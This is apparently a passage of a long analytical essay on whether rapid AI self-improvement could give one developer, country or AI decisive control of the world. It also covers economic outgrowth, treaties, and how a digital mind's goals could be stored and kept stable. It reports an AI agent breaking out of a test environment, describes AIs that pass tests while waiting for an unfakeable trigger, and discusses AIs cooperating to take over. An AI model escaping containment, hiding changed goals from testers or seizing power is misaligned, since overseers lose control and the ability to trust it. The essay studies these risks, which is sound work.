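Eth and Davidson's condition that *r* be greater than 1 is a special case because it assumes that doubling the software doubles the amount of research done. The second and third numbers then multiply to 1, so only the return to research matters. While people still do part of the work, doubling the software less than doubles the research.

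Cunningham and colleagues estimate from past data that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the return to research is 1, the loop sustains itself when those 4.5 points roughly double research effort, which requires each point to add about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

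Cunningham and colleagues estimated what a point has been worth in practice from the fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic staff reported. That works out to about 9% per point over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8, well short of 15%. The true figure is probably lower, since they think staff overstated the gain and labour is only part of research. However, the value of a point has been rising. They conclude that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself but is getting stronger.

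METR's finding, which came two months later, is consistent with this conclusion, because a loop below the threshold can still double the pace of progress. If a loop has half the strength needed to reach the threshold, and growth in staff and chips adds one percentage point to the growth of software, the better software adds another half point, then a quarter, and so on, for a total approaching two points. Software would then improve twice as fast as it would from staff and chips alone, but its growth would settle at that rate rather than keep accelerating.

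Whether the pace keeps rising would distinguish the two cases. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But progress has been faster for only one year, which is a short record for inferring a runaway trend.

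The writer Ramez Naam gives the lowest recent estimate of the self-improvement loop's strength. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but thinks that each advance requires exponentially more resources and that AI may have to improve just to keep progress at its current pace.

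Naam refers to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own figures imply that the loop has a little over half the necessary strength. This result is sensitive to how much research effort has grown. If labour counts for half of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles the effort, and the loop has to become about three and a half times stronger. If effort has grown only 1.3 to 1.6 times over those 16 points, the loop has to become 5 to 10 times stronger, which matches the shortfall Naam gives. The 1.3 to 1.6 range is worked back from his estimate using the same formula and is not his own calculation. The disagreement could therefore depend on how much AI has added to research.

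Part of Naam's case in September was that nobody was seeing signs of runaway acceleration. That is still true, but progress at Anthropic has sped up substantially, and METR has since attributed most of the change to AI. This makes a very small gain harder to believe, and I think the loop is now less likely to fall far short of the threshold, though the published evidence doesn't show that it exceeds it.

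Forecasts also differ widely. A small survey in 2025 asked AI forecasting experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, how likely a threefold acceleration was by 2029 in effective compute, which combines chips with algorithmic progress. The experts gave a median probability of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI could plausibly build its own successor without human help. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he says he reached this view reluctantly. Even full automation would lead to an explosion only if *r* is high enough, so Clark's forecast doesn't imply one.

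### How large a lead, and for how long

None of this evidence measures one developer's lead over the others. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with its rivals. The gap between the 1.9 and 1.4 figures doesn't show that Anthropic is outpacing its rivals either, because both of METR's explanations for the gap concern how the scale measures capability. If every developer doubled its pace, their order might stay the same.

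Evidence suggests that AI progress has accelerated at more than one company. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Several companies now make such models. Hanson argued in 2008 that an idea that speeds up its inventor can speed up everyone else once they learn it.

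Secrecy slows that process. Anthropic said it redacted information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes it knows things that would help its rivals. A developer can also keep its best models to itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. A rival or government that saw only released products might not notice a growing lead until late.

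A lead could also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest gains in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and slower gains in messier fields. An AI could therefore get far ahead at improving algorithms but not at politics, persuasion or running factories. That would satisfy part of premise 1, but the takeover scenario also requires an AI much better than its opponents at the skills that win conflicts.

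The model behind *r* shows how the speed of progress changes a lead even when developers copy nothing from each other. In one example, two developers have equal numbers of chips, and one automates its research three months before the other. The first doubling takes each of them four months, as in the table.

If *r* is 1, the leader's software stays about 1.7 times as capable as that of the follower, which remains three months behind. If *r* is 0.7, progress slows and the gap in capability shrinks to only a few per cent by the tenth doubling. If *r* is 2, the gap is less than twofold when the follower starts. But when the leader finishes its tenth doubling, a little over 13 months after it began, the follower has completed only about four, so the leader's software is about 64 times as capable.

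Having more chips than a rival can lengthen the delay itself. In the same model, a developer with twice as many chips finishes every stage in half the time. With an *r* of 2, it would approach the limits of the model in about 7 months, while a rival that started on the same day with half as many chips would take about 14. Better secrecy would also lengthen the delay by preventing the follower from skipping steps that the leader has already taken, while theft or copying would shorten it.

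However fast an intelligence explosion is, the leader eventually runs into physical limits or some other obstacle, and a follower that is free to continue reaches the same point later. In the example with equal chips, the follower gets there three months after the leader. An intelligence explosion could therefore create an enormous lead, but the lead would be temporary unless the leader used those months to keep the follower from catching up.

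## Whether a lead could become control of the world

A developer whose AI is far ahead has limited time to stop others from catching up. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that the outcome depends on how long the takeoff, the climb from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, lasts compared with the leading project's head start over the next. In past technology races, such as those for nuclear weapons and satellites, the runner-up typically trailed by a few months to a few years. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and probably none will gain a decisive strategic advantage. If it lasts several months, either could happen.

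The holder of such an advantage might not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not try to conquer the world. Bostrom thinks an AI would be less likely to hold back. Human leaders are unsure what will work, value extra power less as they gain more, and need soldiers and officials to go along with them. An AI might have a goal that more resources would always help it achieve, and it could act through copies of itself that needed no persuading. This argument depends on the AI having such a goal, which a fast takeoff doesn't guarantee.

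### Outgrowing everyone else

In Bostrom's scenario, the leader wins by force or subversion. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, describes one in which a country attacks nobody but grows until the rest of the world is tiny by comparison.

Ordinary exponential growth doesn't allow this. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same rate, it will always be eight times the size. But once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to make more workers, who produce more output, which pays for still more workers. Davidson argues that the growth rate itself would then keep rising. (He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.)

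His simplified model is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y is output, Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The formula follows from assuming that an economy's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, so that an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose two rivals follow the same path, with one three months behind the other. The leader starts with an output of 1 and doubles it in the first year. After t months its output is 24/(24 − t), and the follower's is 24/(27 − t). The table compares this pair with two rivals who are also three months apart but whose output grows exponentially, doubling every year.

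| Month | Leader's output, accelerating | Follower's output, accelerating | Ratio, accelerating | Ratio, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.13 | 1.19 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| 18 | 4 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.19 |
| 21 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1.19 |
| 23 | 24 | 6 | 4 | 1.19 |

In both cases the follower is three months behind the leader. With exponential growth, the leader's output stays 19% higher than the follower's, but with accelerating growth the percentage gap widens, because the leader's output doubles in twelve months, then six, then three. The formula gives infinite output at month 24, so some physical limit must slow growth before then. Davidson thinks that with the best possible technology, both AI labour and physical infrastructure might double within weeks.

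### Using space to keep a lead

A leader that has reached the limits of technology can still keep a follower from catching up by taking resources the follower can't make, and space is full of them. Davidson points out that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so collectors that caught only 0.1% of the Sun's output would gather at least a million times as much energy as Earth receives.

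A country could use a temporary lead in technology to gain a permanent lead in resources. Suppose it produces 90% of the world's output when large-scale industry in space becomes possible, and claims 90% of the solar system's resources. Its rivals might later learn everything it knows, but they would still have only 10% of the energy and material.

In that example, the country takes only a share equal to its share of output. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the solar system. One reason to think it might is that an industry in space could build itself. Solar collectors would power asteroid mining, and the asteroids would supply material for more collectors. If the number of collectors doubled every year, a rival who began four years late would have to start with sixteen times as many as the leader did to draw level. The last seven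 doublings would produce more than 99% of the final total, so the project might look like an ordinary mining business for most of the construction period.

The first mover would have problems too. A ring of collectors close to the Sun shades any ring farther out, so a latecomer with more heat-resistant equipment could build inside the first mover's ring and take its light. While the project was still small, it would depend on launch sites and factories on Earth, which other countries could attack. They would have a strong motive to attack if they understood that whoever took the solar system could dominate them afterwards.

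### Trade and imitation

The two rivals in the table grow separately. If they traded freely, each one's growth would depend on their combined output, so both would grow at the same percentage rate and the ratio between them would not change. The US produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it stopped trading with the rest of the world, the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it.

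A country or trading bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the world. Davidson thinks one could plausibly reach that share. The US and its allies together already have more than half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar gain from AI would take the US to about 70%.

No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and a country that stopped trading would have to work out how to build them. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A country that produced more than half of the world's output before would still produce more than half, and if its economy doubled every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss.

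Davidson finds it harder to answer the objection that followers can copy technology that a leader has to discover. When OpenAI announced o1, an early reasoning model, it published a graph showing that the model did better the longer it worked on a problem, and he thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek then copied and improved on American training techniques to make its R1 model. Rivals can also train their own models on the outputs of a model they pay to use, and can take apart any chip or robot they buy.

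Commerce would spread the technology even without theft. Suppose American companies have the best AI, while most of the world's factories and factory workers are elsewhere. The companies will compete to sell their AI's advice to foreign manufacturers, such as those in Germany. The AI then teaches German workers to build advanced robots, and Germany ends up with robots that can build more robots. The US government could ban such sales, but that would cost American companies a lot of revenue and might shift the business to Chinese companies.

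Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only if it made a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort. He thinks the most likely scenario is an American-led bloc that builds on existing export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian states.

One LessWrong reader, replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, thought leaks would become much rarer once AIs did all the research, because human employees wouldn't know the secrets and human spies couldn't join a company staffed by AIs in a data centre. This is a good answer to the concern about leaked research methods, but it applies less to the robots in Germany, because the leader has sold those openly.

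A leading bloc might also have trouble staying together. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this may prefer a rule that prevents anyone from outgrowing the others. Davidson doubts that this worry would stop a single country from trying to outgrow the others, because its government could prevent part of its economy from breaking away. He also doubts that it would stop a bloc that shared an ideology.

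All this concerns countries, but companies build the AI. A company could keep secrets more easily than a country because it has fewer competing internal interests. But it would start with far less physical capital, meaning factories, machines and buildings. The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. In Davidson's example, a company with $1 trillion of it has nine months before rivals catch up with its AI. To overtake the rest of the world in that time, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. He had estimated elsewhere that soon after AGI, capital would take about a year to double. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, since the company's AI would by then have gone through a software intelligence explosion, but he still thinks the company is unlikely to overtake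 the rest of the world.

### Competing immortals and armed rivals

MacAskill's book stressed that AGI might progress rapidly and would in principle be immortal. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that immortality is far from enough for a takeover, because one can easily imagine a decentralised world of competing immortals. He gives the example of bacteria, which compete with each other. Until recently, he says, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal.

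The same reply applies to the argument from skill. Planning better than any human gives an AI no advantage over neighbours that plan equally well. To rule, one power would have to become stronger than all the others combined, and Hanson doubts that any AI will improve suddenly enough to do that.

Davidson's model describes another way a lead could become control of the world, in which a whole economy builds up its lead over years. But the leader needs half the world's output and must stop ideas from spreading for a long time. Hanson could fairly say that these conditions are nearly as demanding as the one he already doubted.

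Davidson also sets military action aside, which may be the largest gap in the economic argument. The reader on LessWrong thought that even a small nation could outgrow the world with a long enough head start, but only if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. In the table, the leader is only 25% larger than the follower after a year, but four times as large eleven months later. A follower that foresees this has the most reason to act while the two are still nearly equal. It could bomb data centres, cut off supplies or threaten nuclear war.

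Nuclear weapons make economic size a poor measure of control. A country with a hundredth of the leader's output could still destroy the leader's cities. Under the stricter definition of a decisive strategic advantage, the leader needs an effective countermeasure to every such attack. Superintelligence might invent these countermeasures, perhaps by disabling missiles before launch, but economic growth doesn't automatically provide them.

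Still, early action requires the follower to recognise the danger in time and be willing to risk a war over it. The Soviet Union fell behind economically for decades without starting one. A leader might also keep its rivals calm by sharing some of the gains or by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty. Davidson mentions such a promise as a way to make them tolerate the leader's expansion into space.

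### The gap between developers in late 2026

The leading AI developers are currently close in capability. In October, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Less than three weeks later, *The Epoch Brief* reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

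That is eight points above Argon. In May, Epoch AI also found an eight-point gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. That gap corresponded to about four months of progress.

Open-weight models seem to be further behind in some areas than others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts their lag in hacking and other cyber skills at six to seven months as of October. Two months earlier, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that a British government institute had estimated four to seven months. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't tune their models to questions they haven't seen, so the private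 tests may better reflect the true gap.

Estimates of China's lag in AI also differ. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag could reach nine months as export controls and other pressures take effect. China Daily, a state-run newspaper, puts the difference in performance at around 3%, the smallest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The two figures may be compatible, because improving by a few per cent on a benchmark can take months.

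Access to chips may be a better guide to the future than current scores. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China. However, several companies share the American chips. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American "frontier champions" with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese companies. An American company trying to dominate would have to hold off all of them and its American rivals.

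On the public evidence, nobody has anything like a decisive strategic advantage. Whether the present gaps could grow into one depends on whether progress keeps accelerating. If progress is steady, a seven-month lag remains a minor disadvantage. In the accelerating example, a leader seven months ahead would be 1.6 times the follower's size after a year and eight times its size by month 23.

### The proposal to limit capability

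In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits on how capable their models may become. He suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen (lower is better). Each developer would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power, but that society also has to limit how far superintelligence exceeds people. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* similarly says that no one company or oligopoly should control the economy. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety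 methods improve and human abilities grow. OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind. The company says it paused development of its strongest models in September because one of its AI agents had broken out of a test environment, and that the pause hurt its competitive position.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that the scores reflect only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model learns to do things like write code and solve science problems.

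Scores for text prediction leave out large gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that predicted text about equally well. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that prediction scores are hard to compare between companies, because they also depend on the training data and on how each model divides text into pieces.

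Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much capping perplexity would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability has risen about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of closed models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress.

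A working limit would make it harder for one developer to pull far ahead, because the leader would have to wait at each threshold while the others approached. But the effect might not last. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that developers could use the wait to find better training methods. A developer that found many could jump ahead as soon as the limit rose. There are already signs of unreleased progress. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's published scores show a further improvement from GPT-6.2 to its next internal model.

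Enforcement is the other difficulty. Altman and Brockman's post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. An effective enforcer would need access to every advanced AI project in the world and the power to stop it. In his review on Overcoming Bias, Hanson raised the general worry that central powers strong enough to limit competition between nations might produce the dominance that people like MacAskill fear.

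### What counts as one power

Control by "one superintelligence" could mean several arrangements. Even the decision-making agency in Bostrom's definition of a singleton could be one program, millions of programs or a mixture of programs and people.

Many copies of one AI might act as a single power. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AGI to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. No one in the regime would have had a reason to overthrow it.

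Copies of a model form one power only if they pursue the same outcome for the world and can coordinate to bring it about. If two companies each run the same model with the goal of making its owner rich, the copies have the same instructions but are still rivals, because they have different owners.

Different AIs could also join forces. MacAskill's book, as quoted in Hanson's review, allows that many AIs might take over together. Two systems with different goals might even agree to replace themselves with a successor that gives some weight to each one's goals. One system would then rule, although neither of the originals had won. The close race between developers is therefore less reassuring, since several evenly matched AIs could cooperate against everybody else.

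The third possibility is a small group of people who rule through loyal AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let such a group, or even one person, seize a country. Past dictators have needed many people to fight and govern for them, and those people could refuse, but AI soldiers and officials built to obey would not. Davidson thinks a group with this much control could also block the trade that spreads technology, which would remove an obstacle to outgrowing the world. The superintelligence would be the group's tool for taking power, and the group's values would prevail.

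### Lock-in by treaty

Several powers could also fix the future without any of them winning. Suppose two AI-run states are deciding whether to fight over 100 units of resources. The first has a 60% chance of victory, and a war would destroy 20 units. On average, fighting would bring the first state 48 units and the second 32. If they instead divide the resources 60 to 40, both do better. (These numbers are invented, but any war that destroys something leaves room for a similar bargain.)

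States often fail to make such bargains because they can't trust each other to keep them. MacAskill argues in the Forethought essay that AGI could remove this obstacle. The two sides would write a treaty and build all their military and police AIs to obey it. Each would need to verify that the other had done so, which would require understanding the inner workings of neural networks much better than anyone does today. He thinks a treaty that could be verified this way could bind both sides indefinitely. He expects both to want at least some treaties of this kind, though not necessarily permanent ones.

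If a treaty covered every powerful state, its enforcement system might qualify as a singleton, even if it only prevented violations. This would differ from one superintelligence winning, because the treaty would preserve a compromise between several sets of values. Such a compromise can still be value lock-in under Finnveden and colleagues' definition.

Accelerating growth makes the bargain harder to reach. In the earlier table, the leader's share of the two rivals' combined output rises from 56% at month 12 to 80% at month 23. A leader that expects this has a reason to delay signing until it can demand a larger share, while the follower wants to sign at once. Even a treaty signed early could fail if the leader could later retrain its AIs to ignore it. A lasting peace would therefore require AIs whose goals even their owners could no longer change.

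## How a digital mind's goals could be copied and kept without error

A treaty between AI-run states, like the rule of a single AI, lasts only if the AIs that enforce it keep their original goals. Suppose an AI has definite goals, and its operator knows what they are and wants to keep them. (Whether training can produce such an AI is a separate question.) The operator then has to preserve the data that makes up the AI and stop its goals from changing as it learns. Engineers largely know how to do the first, but the second is much harder to guarantee.

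### Storing a mind instead of a text

A written constitution preserves its authors' words, but later readers must decide how they apply to things the authors never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues give the Bible as an example. Its authors have more influence today than people who lived before writing, yet they recorded too little of their thinking for anyone to work out what they would have thought about the dilemmas new technology creates.

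People can ask a stored mind new questions. Suppose a constitution gives every adult one vote, and people later learn to make digital copies of themselves. The text doesn't settle whether the copies can vote. But an AI that had spent years discussing the constitution with its founders, including many odd cases, could explain what the rule was for and what the founders would probably have wanted. It could also keep a large amount of data about them to help predict their opinions.

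If whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer) became possible, the founders might even store copies of themselves. This would preserve their goals in great detail, but also their human weaknesses. Each copy might pursue its own happiness and come into conflict with the others. Human values also shift with age, hunger and social pressure. Finnveden and colleagues therefore expect that designing a new kind of mind would give more control over its goals than copying a human one.

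### Majority votes and error-correcting codes

A digital mind is a long string of bits, each 0 or 1. Radiation and worn-out parts occasionally flip a bit. Because only two values are possible, a repair program can restore the original exactly. In a continuous quantity, like the groove of a vinyl record, small errors build up with each copy.

The mathematician von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, worked out how quickly a memory fails without repair. If a bit starts out correct and flips with probability ε in each period, the probability that it is correct after *s* periods is

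½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ.

If a bit has a 0.001 chance of flipping each year, it has only a 57% chance of being correct after a thousand years. After five thousand years the chance is about 50%, no better than guessing.

The simplest way to correct errors is to keep several copies and use the majority value at each position. If two copies out of three have a 1 in some position and the third has a 0, the repair program changes the 0 to a 1. An error survives only if most of the copies go wrong in the same position before the next repair.

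The table applies this to a mind of 10 trillion bits over a billion years. The figures are only illustrative and assume that each bit in each copy flips with probability 0.001 a year, that the flips are independent, and that a majority vote repairs all the copies once a year.

| Copies | Copies that must fail together | Expected wrong bits after a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 5 trillion (half of all bits) |
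| 5 | 3 | about 5 trillion |
| 9 | 5 | about 1.3 billion |
| 13 | 7 | about 17,000 |
| 17 | 9 | about 0.24 |
| 21 | 11 | about 0.0000035 |

With 21 copies, a majority vote gets a bit wrong only if at least 11 copies of that bit flip in the same year. There are 352,716 ways to choose 11 copies out of 21, so the probability is about 352,716 × 0.001¹¹, or 3.5 × 10⁻²⁸. Multiplying by 10¹³ bits and 10⁹ years gives 0.0000035 expected errors. With nine copies, there would be more than one new error in an average year. The 21 copies would take up about 26 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary hard drives.

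Repairing the copies matters as much as making them. If the vote took place every ten years instead of every year, the 21 copies would accumulate about 29,000 errors over the same period. Gács (1986) notes that information stored during a computation decays, so the system has to maintain it actively. To preserve the mind for a billion years, something has to keep supplying power, running the votes and replacing old hardware.

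Error-correcting codes can protect data using less storage than whole copies. They add check bits, each of which depends on many bits of the message. A simple check bit might record whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s, so that a single flip in the group causes a mismatch. Many overlapping checks can locate the error as well as detect it.

The noisy-channel theorem gives the limit on how well such codes can work. For a given level of noise, there is a fixed proportion of extra bits beyond which a good enough code can make the chance of error as small as one likes, provided that the message is long. If 0.1% of bits flip between repairs, the minimum is only about 1.2% of extra storage, far less than 20 extra copies. The theorem doesn't show how to construct the code, but the best modern codes come close to the limit. (Someone would still want copies in several places,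 because no code can recover a mind from a computer that a meteor has destroyed.)

### Computing with unreliable parts

A digital mind can make errors in processing information as well as in storing it, and the components that check for errors can fail too. Von Neumann proposed feeding the same data into several identical machines and using the majority's answer as the input to the next step. But if a single component outputs the result of the final vote, the whole system can't be more reliable than that component.

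Von Neumann removed this limit by replacing each wire with a bundle of wires. A bundle carries a "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are active and a "no" if at most 7% are. Some components do the computing, and others push each bundle back toward having all its wires active or none, which corrects small errors before they build up. Adding wires helps only if each component fails in less than about 1% of its operations.

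Von Neumann considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes that was meant to run for eight hours between errors. If every component failed once in 200 operations, each wire would have to be replaced by a bundle of about 14,000, which was impractical in 1952. But increasing each bundle by a quarter, to 17,500 wires, would make the computer about 1,600 times as reliable.

This steep improvement keeps the cost of very long computations manageable:

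1. If each operation uses *r* times as much hardware, its probability of failure falls to roughly e⁻ᶜʳ, where *c* is a constant.
2. A computation with *w* operations then has about we⁻ᶜʳ expected failures.
3. To keep that number below some small target δ, *r* has to be about ln(w/δ)/c.
4. The total number of operations is *w* times *r*, so it grows in proportion to w log w.

The redundancy each operation needs for a computer with unreliable parts to compute reliably grows with the logarithm of the number of operations, so a computation of 10⁴⁰ operations needs only about twice as much per operation as one of 10²⁰. Von Neumann argued for this logarithmic growth, and Dobrushin and Ortyukov later made his argument rigorous, according to *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023). *Reliable Computation in Computing Systems Designed from Unreliable Components*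 (1968) reports that the memory can also consist entirely of unreliable parts.

Many computations need even fewer extra components. Pippenger (1985) showed in *On Networks of Noisy Gates* that for almost all functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, using unreliable components increases the number needed by at most a constant factor. Some functions do require the logarithmic factor, though. Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis proved this in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks* for the parity function, which determines whether the number of 1s in the input is odd or even.

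### When errors aren't independent

The calculation for 21 copies depends on the copies failing independently. Von Neumann made a similar assumption about his components and called it unrealistic, because the chance of failure can change with a component's history and surroundings.

Suppose that in one bad year, perhaps because of a burst of radiation, the chance of a flip rises from 0.001 to 0.1 in every copy, but the flips are otherwise still independent. That year would leave more than 13 million wrong bits, far more than a billion ordinary years would.

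A fault shared by every copy could be worse. If a bug in the repair program writes the same wrong bit into all of them, the next vote will keep that bit. If the chance of such a fault is one in a million each year, the operator should expect about a thousand in a billion years, whether there are 21 copies or 2,100. Von Neumann noticed a similar danger in circuits that feed their output back into their input, because they can in effect store an error and keep repeating it.

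An operator can reduce these risks by keeping the copies far apart, using several kinds of hardware and repair software, and updating one site at a time. These precautions would make the copies fail more independently, but the remaining risk is harder to calculate than the risk in the table. The arithmetic shows that random flips needn't limit how long a mind lasts. The main danger to the data comes from events that affect many copies at once, including deliberate attacks.

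### Learning can change goals without any error

Error correction keeps the AI's data intact and its programs running as designed, but it can't prevent changes that come from running those programs correctly. An AI that rules a changing world has to learn new facts and new ways of doing things. If an argument convinces it to give up one of its goals, error correction won't undo the change, because no data has been corrupted. The same argument may also convince every copy that hears it.

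This would be less of a problem if the goals were in a separate file that learning never altered. The operator could then protect the file and let the rest of the AI change freely. Robin Hanson, quoted in Tomasik's essay *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, thinks it may be possible to build competitive AIs that keep their values in small protected modules. But he also notes that in larger complex systems, many parts influence what the system does, so it becomes harder to isolate the ones that encode values. Human values seem to be spread out in this way, across many habits of thought and intuitions.

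Even if an AI's goals are stored in a protected file, the AI still has to interpret what they refer to in the world. Suppose one goal is to protect every human life, and people later learn to split, merge and pause their minds. The AI would then have to decide what counts as a life. Its understanding of the goal, and so its behaviour, could change greatly even if the file stayed exactly the same.

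Self-improvement adds another risk. Tomasik quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that an AI that modifies itself a billion times without proving its changes correct is practically certain to go wrong, because each change could fail. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of failing, there would be about a thousand failures on average. A 99% chance of no failures would require a risk of about one in 100 billion per change. Proofs could in principle make the risk that low, but Tomasik doubts that they will be available for the hard-to-interpret learning systems that people actually build. He suspects that the easier it is to prove things about a system, the less freely it can learn.

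### Asking the original mind

Finnveden and colleagues accept that individual AIs' goals might sometimes drift, but describe how an institution made up of many AIs could stay stable. Such an institution might, for example, enforce a ban on certain weapons. After a million years, its engineers might design a machine to deflect asteroids away from Earth. The machine could also steer an asteroid into a city, so someone would have to decide whether the ban covers it.

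Because the engineers may have drifted during their long careers, the institution gives the decision to a copy of the original judge, an AI it has stored unaltered since the ban began. The copy learns what it needs to know about asteroids and the machine, then rules. The institution starts a fresh copy for the next case.

Even a short briefing could affect the ruling. A judge who first hears about the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs might approve the machine, while one who first hears about the city might forbid it. So for an important decision, the institution wakes many copies and gives them the evidence in different orders. Some of them can advise on how to brief the others, and afterwards they can all compare their reasoning. If the ruling depends on the order of the evidence, the judges will probably agree that something has gone wrong. Finnveden and colleagues think this process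 could remove much, though perhaps not all, of the arbitrariness.

A less-informed copy can also check a better-informed one. Suppose one judge studies the machine for a year and concludes that the institution should abandon the whole ban. A fresh copy of the judge who reads an accurate summary of this conclusion may be confident that the first judge has broken a rule neither ever wanted to break. But a summary that omits crucial information can easily make a good decision sound terrible. The fresh copy therefore needs either a strict standard for what counts as an accurate summary or a very high bar for overruling the better-informed judge.

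The AIs that do the institution's everyday work only need to be motivated to follow the rulings the judges would make, and to ask when they are unsure, so they don't need to interpret the ban themselves. Supervisors can then check whether an AI predicts those rulings accurately and is motivated to follow them, which is simpler than checking whether it understands a complicated set of values.

Workers with short tasks can be reset to a well-tested state after each one, but resetting an engineer that needs years to design the asteroid machine would erase what it had learned. Copies that spend much less time on the project therefore have to approve each new design. They may not recognise the best design, but they can block one that looks catastrophic.

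The institution would also test its AIs in simulated emergencies. An AI whose goals had changed might behave well in every test and wait for a signal that the testers couldn't fake, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are easy to check but very hard to find. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising AIs more closely whenever such a signal appears, and using tools to read their internal computations. A good enough tool might reveal that an AI's goals had changed without exposing the supervisor to the argument that changed them.

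Voting among the judges, like voting among stored bits, gives less protection against errors they share. If nine judges each err independently in 10% of cases, the majority is wrong in only about 0.09% of cases. But copies of one mind share its blind spots. A flaw in the original's reasoning could lead all nine to accept the same bad argument, whatever order they heard it in, and a reset would restore the flaw. Different briefings can therefore help more with accidental disagreements than with mistakes the judges were always inclined to make.

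### What stability costs

Some arguments might divide the judges every time, or convince them of something that fresh copies always reject. According to Finnveden and colleagues, an institution that put enough weight on preventing drift could refuse to consider such arguments. It would choose a safe option, even if it wasn't the best one, and train weak AIs to recognise these arguments and keep them away from the other AIs.

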